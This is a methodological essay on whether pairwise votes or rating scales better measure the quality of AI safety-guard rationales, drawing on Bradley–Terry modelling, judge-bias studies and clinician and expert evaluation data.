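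Researchers then put the two texts in random order and hide where they came from. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, does both. It also sets a minimum reading time so visitors can't vote without looking. The records of its older votes list which models competed but not which texts, so nobody can work out why a text won or lost.

The question determines what the vote measures. For example, *SlopBench* asks which text is sloppier. With safety rationales, "Which is more accurate?" measures soundness, while "Which would help you more in deciding whether to overturn this block?" measures usefulness. If the question is just "Which is better?", each rater has to decide what "better" means.

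In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had annotators vote on real safety rationales. An LLM judge scored chatbots' replies to people in crisis, for instance on whether a reply checked for suicide risk, and gave its reasons. The researchers ran the judge with three different prompts on 400 replies, which produced three rationales per reply and 1,200 pairs in total. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology and AI alignment voted for the better rationale in each pair, and the majority decided.

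The guidelines told annotators to choose the better rationale overall, considering whether it was well reasoned, referred to specific parts of the reply and matched the score it supported, but not whether that score was correct. This keeps the vote from becoming a judgement of the decisions, but it also means that a well-argued defence of a wrong score can win.

Cai and colleagues told annotators to pick the slightly better rationale when two were close, but 54 of the 1,200 results were still ties. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forced choices hide both indifference and conflict. Someone choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley doesn't care which, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand other people cares a great deal and may be unable to decide. An expert might feel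 a similar conflict between a rationale that covers every risk but gets a dose wrong and an accurate one that leaves out the main risk. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

Two guards may tie on most cases because the cases were too easy, even if one guard is better. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers, and 30 to 40% of votes are draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings.

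### From votes to strengths

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn choices into measurements. He assumed that an item's appeal to someone varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around an average, and that people pick whichever item appeals to them more at the time. The item with the lower average will then win often if the two averages are close, but rarely if they are far apart. The share of votes an item wins therefore shows how far apart the averages are.

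In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to calculate with:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, known as their *Bradley–Terry scores*. If they are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in strength as the logarithm of the odds:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

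Suppose guard A's rationales win 60 votes out of 100 against guard B's. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the difference in strength is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is √(1/60 + 1/40), or about 0.20. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.01 to 0.81. A's true share of the votes could therefore be anywhere from just over 50% to about 69%. With 600 wins out of 1,000, the estimate would still be 0.41, but the interval would narrow to 0.28 to 0.53.

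This calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If ten experts vote on the same ten pairs of rationales, one unusually bad rationale could lose ten of the 100 votes. The real uncertainty is then larger than the calculated uncertainty.

### Several competitors on one scale

With three or more competitors, a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Two competitors can be compared without competing directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the website uses this method to rank dozens of AI models.

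The formula contains only the difference between two strengths, so adding 1,000 to every strength changes none of the predictions. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the strengths add up to zero. Chatbot Arena gave one model, Mixtral-8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) analyses Arena votes with the same model set at 0, which doesn't change the rankings.

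### Why the winner may still be unacceptable

Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, no point on it can mean "acceptable". For example, the slug-pellet rationales R1 and R2 both defend the wrong label, but R1 is polished and R2 is clumsy. If 90 out of 100 experts prefer R1, its strength exceeds R2's by ln(9), or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if both rationales were excellent and 90 experts preferred R1 because it was slightly better. A guard that always wrote like R1 could therefore rank first even if every guard in the ranking was unfit for use.

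Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting raters reject all the texts. They treat rejection as another option and fix its strength at zero. A text's score is then the logarithm of the odds that raters choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means the text is acceptable and a negative one means it isn't.

Suppose the 100 experts can now reject both rationales, and 70 do, while 27 choose R1 and 3 choose R2. R1 scores ln(27/70), or −0.95, and R2 scores ln(3/70), or −3.15. R1 is still 2.2 ahead, but both scores are below zero. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a system that gave only answers that scored well enough gave 70% fewer unacceptable answers than one that always gave its best attempt. Rho and Lee expect raters to be stricter about some questions than others, so a score of zero marks what is acceptable for that particular case.

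Researchers can also collect these rejections and then fail to use them. Rho and Lee point out that HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human votes for training models, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its makers removed those pairs before training. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a public vote on anonymous models, 1,291 votes passed the organisers' checks, including 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad". Counting the 129 as ties would treat two bad answers the same as two equally good ones. Even a clear win may not mean the winner is safer, since the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) often chose answers they had rated no safer than the alternative.

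### When one scale doesn't fit

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, regardless of its opponent. The votes in Cai and colleagues' study don't fit this assumption. One of their prompts asked the LLM judge for a single overall score. The checklist prompt asked for five yes-or-no scores, each with a brief reason. The expert prompt asked for the same five scores, but with fuller criteria, examples and a detailed reason for each.

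| Contest | Wins for the first | Ties | Wins for the second | First's win rate without ties | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert v. overall | 250 | 17 | 133 | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Expert v. checklist | 316 | 16 | 68 | 82.3% | 1.54 |
| Checklist v. overall | 208 | 21 | 171 | 54.9% | 0.20 |

If one scale fitted all three prompts, the expert prompt would lead the overall prompt by about 1.54 + 0.20 = 1.74 and would win about 85% of the time. It actually won 65%, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Fitting the model to all the votes together, with the checklist prompt at zero, gives the overall prompt 0.11 and the expert prompt 1.09. This ranks the overall prompt above the checklist prompt, even though the overall prompt got fewer votes when the two were compared directly.

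*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the closest match to people's preferences that the model allows. That match can still predict the wrong winner in individual contests, as it does with these votes.

The similarity of the rationales may be part of the reason. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that contests between closely related models were more one-sided than the models' strengths implied. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of the decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. When two texts are nearly alike, people may compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more easily. Cai and colleagues' checklist and expert prompts produce rationales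 of much the same form, so annotators may have easily seen which was more thorough. The expert prompt also asked for longer reasons, so its rationales may have won some votes on length alone.

Correcting for this barely changed the order of the models on Chatbot Arena, because most votes there are between unrelated models. But a company that has updated its guard usually wants to know whether the new version writes better rationales than the old one, and a general ranking is least reliable for such closely related systems. Bakshi and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions directly, and estimate that about 260 direct votes would typically give the win rate to within three percentage points.

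Majority votes can even form a cycle. Suppose a vet ranks three rationales A, B, C from best to worst, a policy specialist ranks them B, C, A, and a safety researcher ranks them C, A, B. Each expert is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% chance for every contest. Such cycles don't seem to matter much on Chatbot Arena, where Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow for them predict new votes hardly any better than models that don't. A small panel of experts from different fields could be more prone to cycles, so researchers should publish the result for each pair as well as the overall strengths.

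### Order and length

Some raters favour whichever text they see first. Suppose A wins 70 votes out of 100 when it is on the left and 50 out of 100 when it is on the right. In log-odds, its lead is 0.85 on the left and zero on the right. The midpoint, 0.42, is the best estimate of A's real lead, and being on the left adds another 0.42. If A had always been on the left, its lead would have looked twice as large as it was. Randomising the order prevents this, and recording the order lets researchers measure the effect. LLM judges can see every pair in both orders, as in an experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, but people might remember how they voted the first time.

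Length and formatting are harder to deal with. *VisionArena* (2024) ranks models that answer questions about images. It puts the high position of one of them, InternVL2, down largely to the style of its answers and not to its abilities. Likert scores are open to the same influence. With votes, researchers can add a term for the difference in length to the formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = a − b + c × (length of A − length of B)

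The fit then estimates c, the effect of extra length on the votes, along with the strengths. Chatbot Arena has made a similar adjustment for length and formatting. But a rationale may be longer because it covers a risk that the shorter one misses, and then the adjustment removes credit it earned. Matching the lengths beforehand avoids guessing how much of the effect was deserved, though it also prevents a rationale from winning on points that needed more room.

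### What the votes respond to

A vote doesn't record why the rater chose one text over another. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to recover the reasons from votes that people had already cast. They drew up a list of twelve attributes that a rationale can have:

- correctness, arithmetic accuracy and freedom from hallucination, meaning invented information
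- consistency with itself and with the information in the question
- completeness, informativeness, conciseness and lack of repetition
- plausibility, faithfulness and grammar

Li and colleagues took 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, which they identified using GPT-4o, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B, scored the competing rationales on every attribute, and three of the researchers did the same for a random sample. The team then trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict people's votes from these scores.

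The researchers used a method called SHAP to find out which attributes the predictions depended on. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the attributes are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Suppose the program gives a rationale a 50% chance of winning without any scores, 70% with only the correctness score, 60% with only the completeness score and 90% with both. If correctness is added first, it contributes 20 points and completeness contributes another 20. If completeness is added first, it contributes 10 and correctness contributes 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so correctness gets 25 points of credit and completeness gets 15. Averaging the size of an attribute's credit over many rationales shows how much it affects the program's predictions overall.

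Li and colleagues conclude that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the top predictors of people's votes. They list the five most influential attributes for each set of questions, once for each LLM judge and once for the human scores, which makes eight lists in all. The attributes that appear most often are these:

| Attribute | Chatbot Arena lists (out of 4) | MT-Bench lists (out of 4) | Lists where a higher score made a win less likely |
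|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Correctness is on every list, which is some evidence that votes reward it. The evidence for plausibility comes mostly from Chatbot Arena. Conciseness counts in a rationale's favour on three lists and against it on two, so it isn't clear whether these voters preferred it. On two of the MT-Bench lists, rationales that contradicted the question less were also less likely to win. Voters probably don't prefer contradictions, and 80 questions may be too few to separate attributes that tend to occur together. Faithfulness is on only one list, and neither the judges nor the researchers could check it directly, because they couldn't see the computation behind a rationale.

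The finding about correctness also depends on whether the judges could recognise a correct rationale. Li and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o couldn't. One rationale made an algebra mistake, and the other only restated the question. The voter chose the one with the mistake, and GPT-4o gave it full marks for correctness. When a judge mistakes a convincing argument for a correct one, the analysis attributes the vote to correctness, even though the voter may have chosen the rationale because it was plausible. The example is also a "both bad" case, since neither rationale reached the right answer.

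All the questions were about mathematics and logic, where a patient reader can often check each step. Safety rationales often rest on specialist facts, so plausibility may count for more in votes on them. The paper's lead researchers gave the human scores themselves, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study should use other raters and measure how well they agree. SHAP explains the program's predictions rather than the voters' thoughts, so it is a good guide to voters only if the program predicts their votes well.

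### A separate score for each attribute

If one vote hides the reason for it, researchers can hold a separate contest for each attribute. Li and colleagues do this with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that uses a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry formula. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the 60% win rate in the earlier example corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Ratings change after every contest:

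new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the predicted chance of winning. With K set at 32, as in *SlopBench*, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points lower adds about 3.

For each attribute, Li and colleagues ignored the human vote and gave the win to the rationale with the higher average score from the three LLM judges. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with the one based on people's votes, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 usually at the top. But they also showed weaknesses that a single ranking would have hidden. Claude-v1 did badly on repetition, and on MT-Bench GPT-3.5-turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency.

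These ratings partly address the objection that a vote doesn't show the reasons behind it. They show how the competitors differ, according to LLM judges, but not which difference decided any particular vote. Experts could provide that information by voting on each attribute separately. Cai and colleagues' annotators considered reasoning, references to the reply and consistency with the score, but cast only one vote per pair, so their votes don't show which of these led them to prefer the expert prompt to the checklist 316 times. Separate votes would still be subject to the halo effect. They would also still be relative, so a guard could rank first for correctness even if most of its rationales were wrong.

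## When scores and votes disagree

An expert can judge two sources of rationales with perfect consistency, and the scores can still favour one source while the votes favour the other. Suppose the expert rates rationales from sources A and B on the same five cases, from 1 to 5, and always votes for the one with the higher score:

| Case | A's score | B's score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
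| 2 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | B |

A wins 60% of the votes, but B has the higher average score, 3.0 to A's 2.8. If a score of 2 or below counts as a failure, A fails 40% of the time and B never fails.

The win rate answers the question of how likely the expert is to prefer A's rationale on a case picked at random. It takes no account of how much better the winner is. The average shows how good a source's rationales are overall, provided that the points are evenly spaced and a very good rationale makes up for a bad one. The failure rate shows how often a source produces something unacceptable. Here is what happens to each number when A's scores change and B still scores 3 every time:

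| A's scores | A's average | A's win rate | A's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 60% | 40% |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2.8 | 40% | 60% |

Raising A's 4s to 5s lifts its average above B's but wins it no extra votes. The top and bottom rows have the same average, but A loses the vote in the bottom row. B's lack of failures also depends on the threshold. If the researchers had counted a 3 as a failure, B would have failed every case and A only 40% of them.

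Which number to use depends on what will happen to the rationales. If they go to users unchecked, B is the safer choice. If a team is collecting training examples and will discard any that score below 4, A is better, because B supplies nothing the team can use. If moderators can see both rationales and rely on the better one, they will get scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, which is better than either source alone.

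Nobody made a mistake in this example, but an expert who gives A a 4 and B a 3 and then votes for B is harder to interpret. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bansal, Dang and Grover in which the same people's ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. In such cases, it matters which format is more reliable.

### The case for votes

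Votes remove the effect of differences in strictness between experts. If one expert gives two rationales a 5 and a 3, and a stricter expert gives them a 3 and a 1, their scores differ on both rationales, but both experts vote for the first.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, all researchers from fine-arts academies. They judged 150 paintings of three types, with five researchers assigned to each type. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. To make the scoring as fair as possible, Zhao and colleagues gave them reference paintings for each point on the scale, which they could consult at any time. After a two-day break, the same experts compared pairs of paintings of the same type on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

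Even with these references, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each group of five saw a different set.

The experts agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured the rankings' similarity with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are all identical. It averaged 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores. But each painting appeared in about 24 pairs and received only one score per expert for each quality, so the rankings from pairs were based on far more judgments. Zhao and colleagues report that pairs keep their advantage when both formats have the same number of judgments.

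They also compared the formats one judgment at a time by converting the scores into votes. A higher score for one painting in a pair counted as a vote for it, and equal scores counted as a tie. On the same pairs of paintings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for the real votes and 0.31 for the converted scores. All five experts, who had spent years on the same kind of painting, agreed on 42% of pairs when they voted and 29% when they scored. Agreement was higher with votes, but both alphas are below 0.67, the usual cut-off for acceptable agreement.

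Voting also took much longer than scoring. The experts spent about 7 hours on scoring and 108 hours voting on pairs. Zhao and colleagues could have used those 108 hours to have many more experts score each painting, which would have made the average scores steadier.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, ran a much smaller comparison. Eight people did three tasks of ten questions each. They scored how well captions described images, chose which of two captioned images had the better match, and chose the better of two captions for the same image. Minni and colleagues converted the scores into votes, leaving out equal scores, and measured agreement between each two people with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The dataset already had ratings from other people, which show how far apart the captions were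 in quality:

| Task | Agreement | Kappa | Average gap in earlier ratings | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores converted to votes | 85% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 10.2 |
| Votes on different images | 95% | 0.85 | 2.57 | 9.5 |
| Votes on the same image | 90% | 0.78 | 1.16 | 9.5 |

(For the scoring task, the gap is the average over all 45 possible pairs of the ten captions.)

Agreement was highest for pairs with different images, but those choices were easy because the options differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. All the disagreement came from one person, who differed from the other seven on two questions. The task with two captions for one image is a fairer test, and more like choosing between two rationales for the same case. People agreed more in this task than when scoring captions, even though the captions were slightly closer in quality. But that lead depends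 on very few votes. Only four of the 80 went against the majority, and two more on other questions would have lowered agreement to 85%, the same as for scores.

### Where ranking did worse

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that whether scoring or ranking worked better depended on what people were judging. They ran four studies using 100 news articles, each with five summaries, one that came with the article and one from each of four computer programs. Two studies were on how coherent the summaries were and two on how repetitive they were. In each study, 60 people recruited online judged the summaries, three per article. Participants either scored each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked all five from best to worst, without ties.

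Steen and Markert calculated alpha for individual summaries. They also split the judgments into two halves with no raters or articles in common, and checked how closely the programs' average results in one half matched those in the other:

| Quality | Format | Alpha | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Scores | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Scores | 0.27 | 0.95 |
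| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence but less reliable for repetition. Steen and Markert think ranking did worse on repetition because most of the summaries had almost none. People who scored them could give a 7 to every summary without repetition, and most of the scores were 7s. People who ranked them had to put five equally good summaries in some order, so the order was probably arbitrary. Some of them complained about this.

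These people weren't experts, and they ranked five texts at a time instead of two. But a vote without ties has the same problem whenever neither text has the fault in question, and many of the worst faults in safety rationales are rare. Suppose source A misstates the policy in 5% of its rationales and source B does so in 15%, independently of each other. On about 81% of cases neither source misstates the policy, and on another 1% both do. If experts vote only on whether the policy is right, and toss a coin when there is nothing to choose between the rationales, the result is:

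A's win rate = (0.95 × 0.15) + ½ × (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.55

A gets the policy wrong in 5% of cases and B in 15%, but A wins only 55% of the votes. A 95% interval around this result would need about 380 votes to exclude 50%. If the experts instead marked each rationale as right or wrong, about 70 rationales from each source would show a difference, assuming the samples matched the true error rates. Allowing ties would also help, because A would then win 77% of the votes that weren't ties. But A could also win 77% if both sources got the policy wrong much more often.

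There is a good case for votes when a quality comes in many degrees, as coherence does, and experts would disagree on where to draw the line between a 3 and a 4. Scores are better for a fault that most rationales don't have.

### Agreement and accuracy

Average scores can be useful even when individual people's scores agree poorly. In Minni and colleagues' study, two people's scores had an average correlation of only 0.65, but the average score across all eight people had a correlation of 0.93 with the dataset's earlier ratings. Steen and Markert's coherence scores had an alpha of just 0.22, yet the averages for the five sources of summaries were almost the same in both halves of the data. Averaging over enough people largely cancels out their individual quirks, but not a bias they all share. A shared bias also raises agreement, so close agreement in these studies, like a high alpha, doesn't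 show that people were right.

Of these studies, Zhao and colleagues' came closest to testing which format is more accurate. Their experts had discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. For sets of three paintings, one from each group, the ranking from votes on pairs matched the experts' order 92% of the time, and the ranking from scores matched it 86% of the time. This is some evidence that votes are more accurate as well as more consistent, although the standard was itself expert opinion.

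There is often a better standard for safety rationales, such as the policy text in the slug-pellet example, though there may be none for paintings.

### Irrelevant features and tiny differences

Putting two texts side by side makes all their differences easier to see, including ones that don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes votes easier to sway. Their judges were four open language models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each pair of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, they recorded which answer a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more polite and accommodating. They told it not to change any facts or correct any mistakes.

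The rewrite reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two answers, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots to sound more assertive. Those chatbots then rose sharply in a ranking based on votes, but much less in one based on scores.

Scores might be stable only because they fail to separate good answers from bad ones, as when a judge gives everything a 6. Tripathi and colleagues' other experiment is evidence against this explanation. It used 400 requests, each with three formatting instructions that a computer program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Each request had one answer that followed all three instructions and one that broke at least one. When neither answer's tone was changed, the judges usually identified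 the better answer with both scores and votes. When the worse answer sounded assertive, the two larger judges' votes became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Their scores stayed about as accurate.

When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, depending on the judge, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of votes.

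In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of votes went against the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. For 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of the votes did. The answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose magnifies very small differences, although these judges were allowed to declare a tie.

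The gaps in the scores may also be small because the answers in the two groups averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left hardly any room for one answer to beat another. When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single pair of scores would often have put the wrong answer ahead. Repeating the vote can't show whether a judge that votes the same way 86 times out of 100 is detecting a real difference that the scale is too coarse to record or reacting to something irrelevant in the same way each time.

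Neither paper tested people, but some of this probably applies to them too. When two rationales have the same substance, any judge, human or model, is left comparing mostly style. This fits Bakshi and colleagues' finding that human votes are unusually one-sided between closely related models. Tripathi and colleagues say the judges' preference for assertive answers is consistent with biases earlier research found in people. People also change their minds. When Zhao and colleagues showed each painting expert 30 pairs a second time, the experts repeated their original answer between 78% and 93% of the time.

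The size of the effect may be quite different for experts. A toxicologist who spots a wrong dose probably won't forgive it because the sentence sounds confident. Also, if a guard model's judgment that a user means harm is only a guess, a rationale that states it as fact is worse than one that admits the doubt, and a careful expert might vote against the assertive tone that the language-model judges favored. However, tone still affected the votes when Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only the formatting instructions, so instructions alone may not stop tone from affecting people's votes either.

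### Scores and votes on safety reasoning

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to safety rationales in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*. Their system, AIDSAFE, writes out how five safety policies apply to a user's request before answering it. One model drafts the reasoning, agents take turns correcting or extending it, and a final agent removes anything repetitive, misleading or contrary to the policies. The researchers compared the results with reasoning that the same underlying model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote on its own. They used 5,000 requests from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts for safety research.

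An LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored the reasoning from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Single model | AIDSAFE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.66 | 4.68 | 0.02 |
| Coherence | 4.93 | 4.96 | 0.03 |
| Completeness | 4.86 | 4.92 | 0.06 |
| Following the policies | 3.85 | 4.27 | 0.42 |

Kumarage and colleagues call the quality in the bottom row faithfulness, meaning faithfulness to the policies, not to how the model decided.

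The coherence scores show a clear ceiling effect. The averages imply that both texts got full marks for at least 89% of the requests.

Claude 3 Sonnet and a second judge, Cohere's Command, also compared the two texts for each request, in random order and with ties allowed. Both clearly favoured AIDSAFE, with win rates that Kumarage and colleagues describe as high, even though the scores show almost no difference on three of the four qualities.

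The judges answered different questions when scoring and voting. The prompts for scoring relevance, coherence and completeness contained the request and the reasoning, but not the policies. The voting prompt included the policies, and following them was the first of four things the judge had to consider. A text that overlooked a policy could therefore get a 5 for completeness and still lose the vote. The votes may reflect differences that the scores miss, or they may only reflect the gap already present in the policy scores, in which case the two formats agree.

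Length may also have played a part, since LLM judges tend to favour longer texts. AIDSAFE's finished reasoning averaged about 600 tokens. The prompt for its first draft, which Kumarage and colleagues say mirrors how a single model would work, specifies "brief reasoning steps", so the single model's texts were probably shorter.

The lowest score on the policy scale is for reasoning that completely contradicts or ignores the policies. A safety team would want to know how many texts received that score, but neither the averages nor the win rates show this.

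Kumarage and colleagues also ran into the problem of ranking nearly equal answers. They had a model write several answers, with its reasoning, to each of 3,000 new requests, and used a safety classifier to pick the best and worst answer to each. They meant to use these pairs to train a model to prefer good reasoning to bad. But when Claude 3 Sonnet scored the reasoning, it rated both the best and worst answers as following the policies closely, with very little difference between them. The classifier had to pick a worst answer for every request, even though there was usually little wrong with the reasoning behind it. To get reasoning with real faults, the researchers had to add misleading statements to the model's instructions.

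### When experts disagree about safety

Kumarage and colleagues used LLM judges instead of people for these comparisons, partly because earlier research had found that people struggle to agree about reasoning when they don't know the right answer. They expected agreement on safety to be even harder, because the policies are complex and the right reply to a harmful request is partly a matter of opinion. People often disagree even about ordinary chatbot answers. Yagubyan cites agreement rates of 81% for human votes on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena.

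Experts sometimes agree closely about safety, as in the AgentAuditor and *FUSE* studies. But one of the three specialists in *FUSE* was stricter than the others, and a preference vote doesn't record how strict a rater is.

Suppose three clinicians rate two rationales, X and Y, for letting a chatbot give fasting advice to someone who may have an eating disorder. A score of 2 or below means the rationale is unacceptable.

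| Clinician | X | Y | Vote | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | X | Both |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | X | Both |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | X | Neither |

The vote for X is unanimous, so a study that collected only votes would report perfect agreement. But the clinicians are divided on the more important question of whether the chatbot should rely on either rationale. Conversely, if their scores were (5,4), (4,5) and (4,4), the votes would split evenly even though all three clinicians would be happy with both rationales.

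With paintings, it makes sense to treat differences in strictness as noise, because little depends on whether a landscape gets a 3 or a 4. But a strict clinician may have a considered view about how much risk a patient should bear. Voting removes this kind of disagreement along with the noise, so some of its greater reliability may come from asking experts an easier question.

The scores alone don't show why the clinicians disagree. The third clinician may have noticed a medical danger that the others missed, may read the policy differently, or may just tend to give low marks. If each point on the scale has a clear anchor, researchers can ask which part of the rationale led to the 2. If the others missed a danger, they can check it and may change their scores. If all three accept the same facts and still disagree, the disagreement is about values or what the policy means, and adding raters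 won't settle it. Steen and Markert make a related point about language, citing Amidei and colleagues' argument that low agreement often reflects real differences in how people perceive a text.

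## Do experts' votes track their own safety ratings?

The three clinicians in that example are fictional, but a large study, *Preferred, Not Safer*, had real clinicians choose the better of two AI-written answers to a medical question and rate both for safety. We can therefore check whether they voted for the answers they considered safer. They judged whole medical answers, and clinical reasoning was only one of the things they rated, so the study bears on rationales for safety decisions only by analogy. Still, in both tasks an expert reads fluent text in which one wrong detail could hurt someone.

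### How the study worked

The judgments come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries cast the study's 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier workshop version by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes.

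Developers also use judgments like these to train models. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to adjust and test a medical model. If clinicians favor the wrong qualities when they vote, a model trained on their votes will learn those qualities.

Clinicians rated answers on several criteria, each with the same five points:

| Score | Meaning |
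|---|---|
| −2 | Severe failure: dangerous or seriously misleading |
| −1 | Notable problems: could mislead, or leaves out key constraints |
| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts |
| +1 | Generally good, with minor problems |
| +2 | Strong |

The researchers count a score of −1 or lower as a failure, so an answer that leaves out an important caveat fails along with one that recommends a lethal dose.

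### Preferred models and safe models

The researchers ranked the models by Bradley–Terry score, which estimates from the votes how strongly each model was preferred. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, two and a half times the 7.2% rate of the second most preferred, so a hospital choosing by votes alone would have picked the model that failed more often.

Two models are too few to show a pattern, so the correlation across all the models matters more. The researchers report a negative association between preference and safety, with a correlation of −0.61. But in the paper's results table, which lists 12 models rather than 13, the correlation between preference strength and the rate of harmlessness failures is only about −0.06, or practically no relationship. The paper also gives −0.61 elsewhere as the change in a different correlation, so its use here may be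 a copying error, though this is only a guess.

Choosing models by votes would make medicine more dangerous if clinicians really preferred the more harmful models, but it wouldn't help if preference and harmlessness are unrelated. Twelve models are too few to tell which is the case. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.06 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so there could be a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

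The text also conflicts with the table on harmlessness. It mentions negative average scores, but no model in the table has one. The table's only negative average is the accuracy score of QwenVL Max, a model that can read images. Negative averages for harmlessness do appear when the researchers group answers by medical specialty, such as −0.13 in intensive care and −0.40 in haematology, but the haematology figure is based on only three questions.

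The models also faced different cases, because each specialty chose models that suited its own work. Some specialties were much harder than others. Clinicians failed 31.2% of pathology answers on harmlessness, but 1.4% of answers on reproductive health. When models interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), 86.9% of their answers failed on accuracy. Only models that can read images took that test, so their overall records include failures on a task that text-only models were not given.

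Differences like these could produce the whole gap between the top two models. Here is an invented example that gives the same overall failure rates:

| | Failures on hard cases | Failures on easy cases | Share of cases that are hard | Overall failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0% | 90% | 18.0% |
| Model B | 24% | 3% | 20% | 7.2% |

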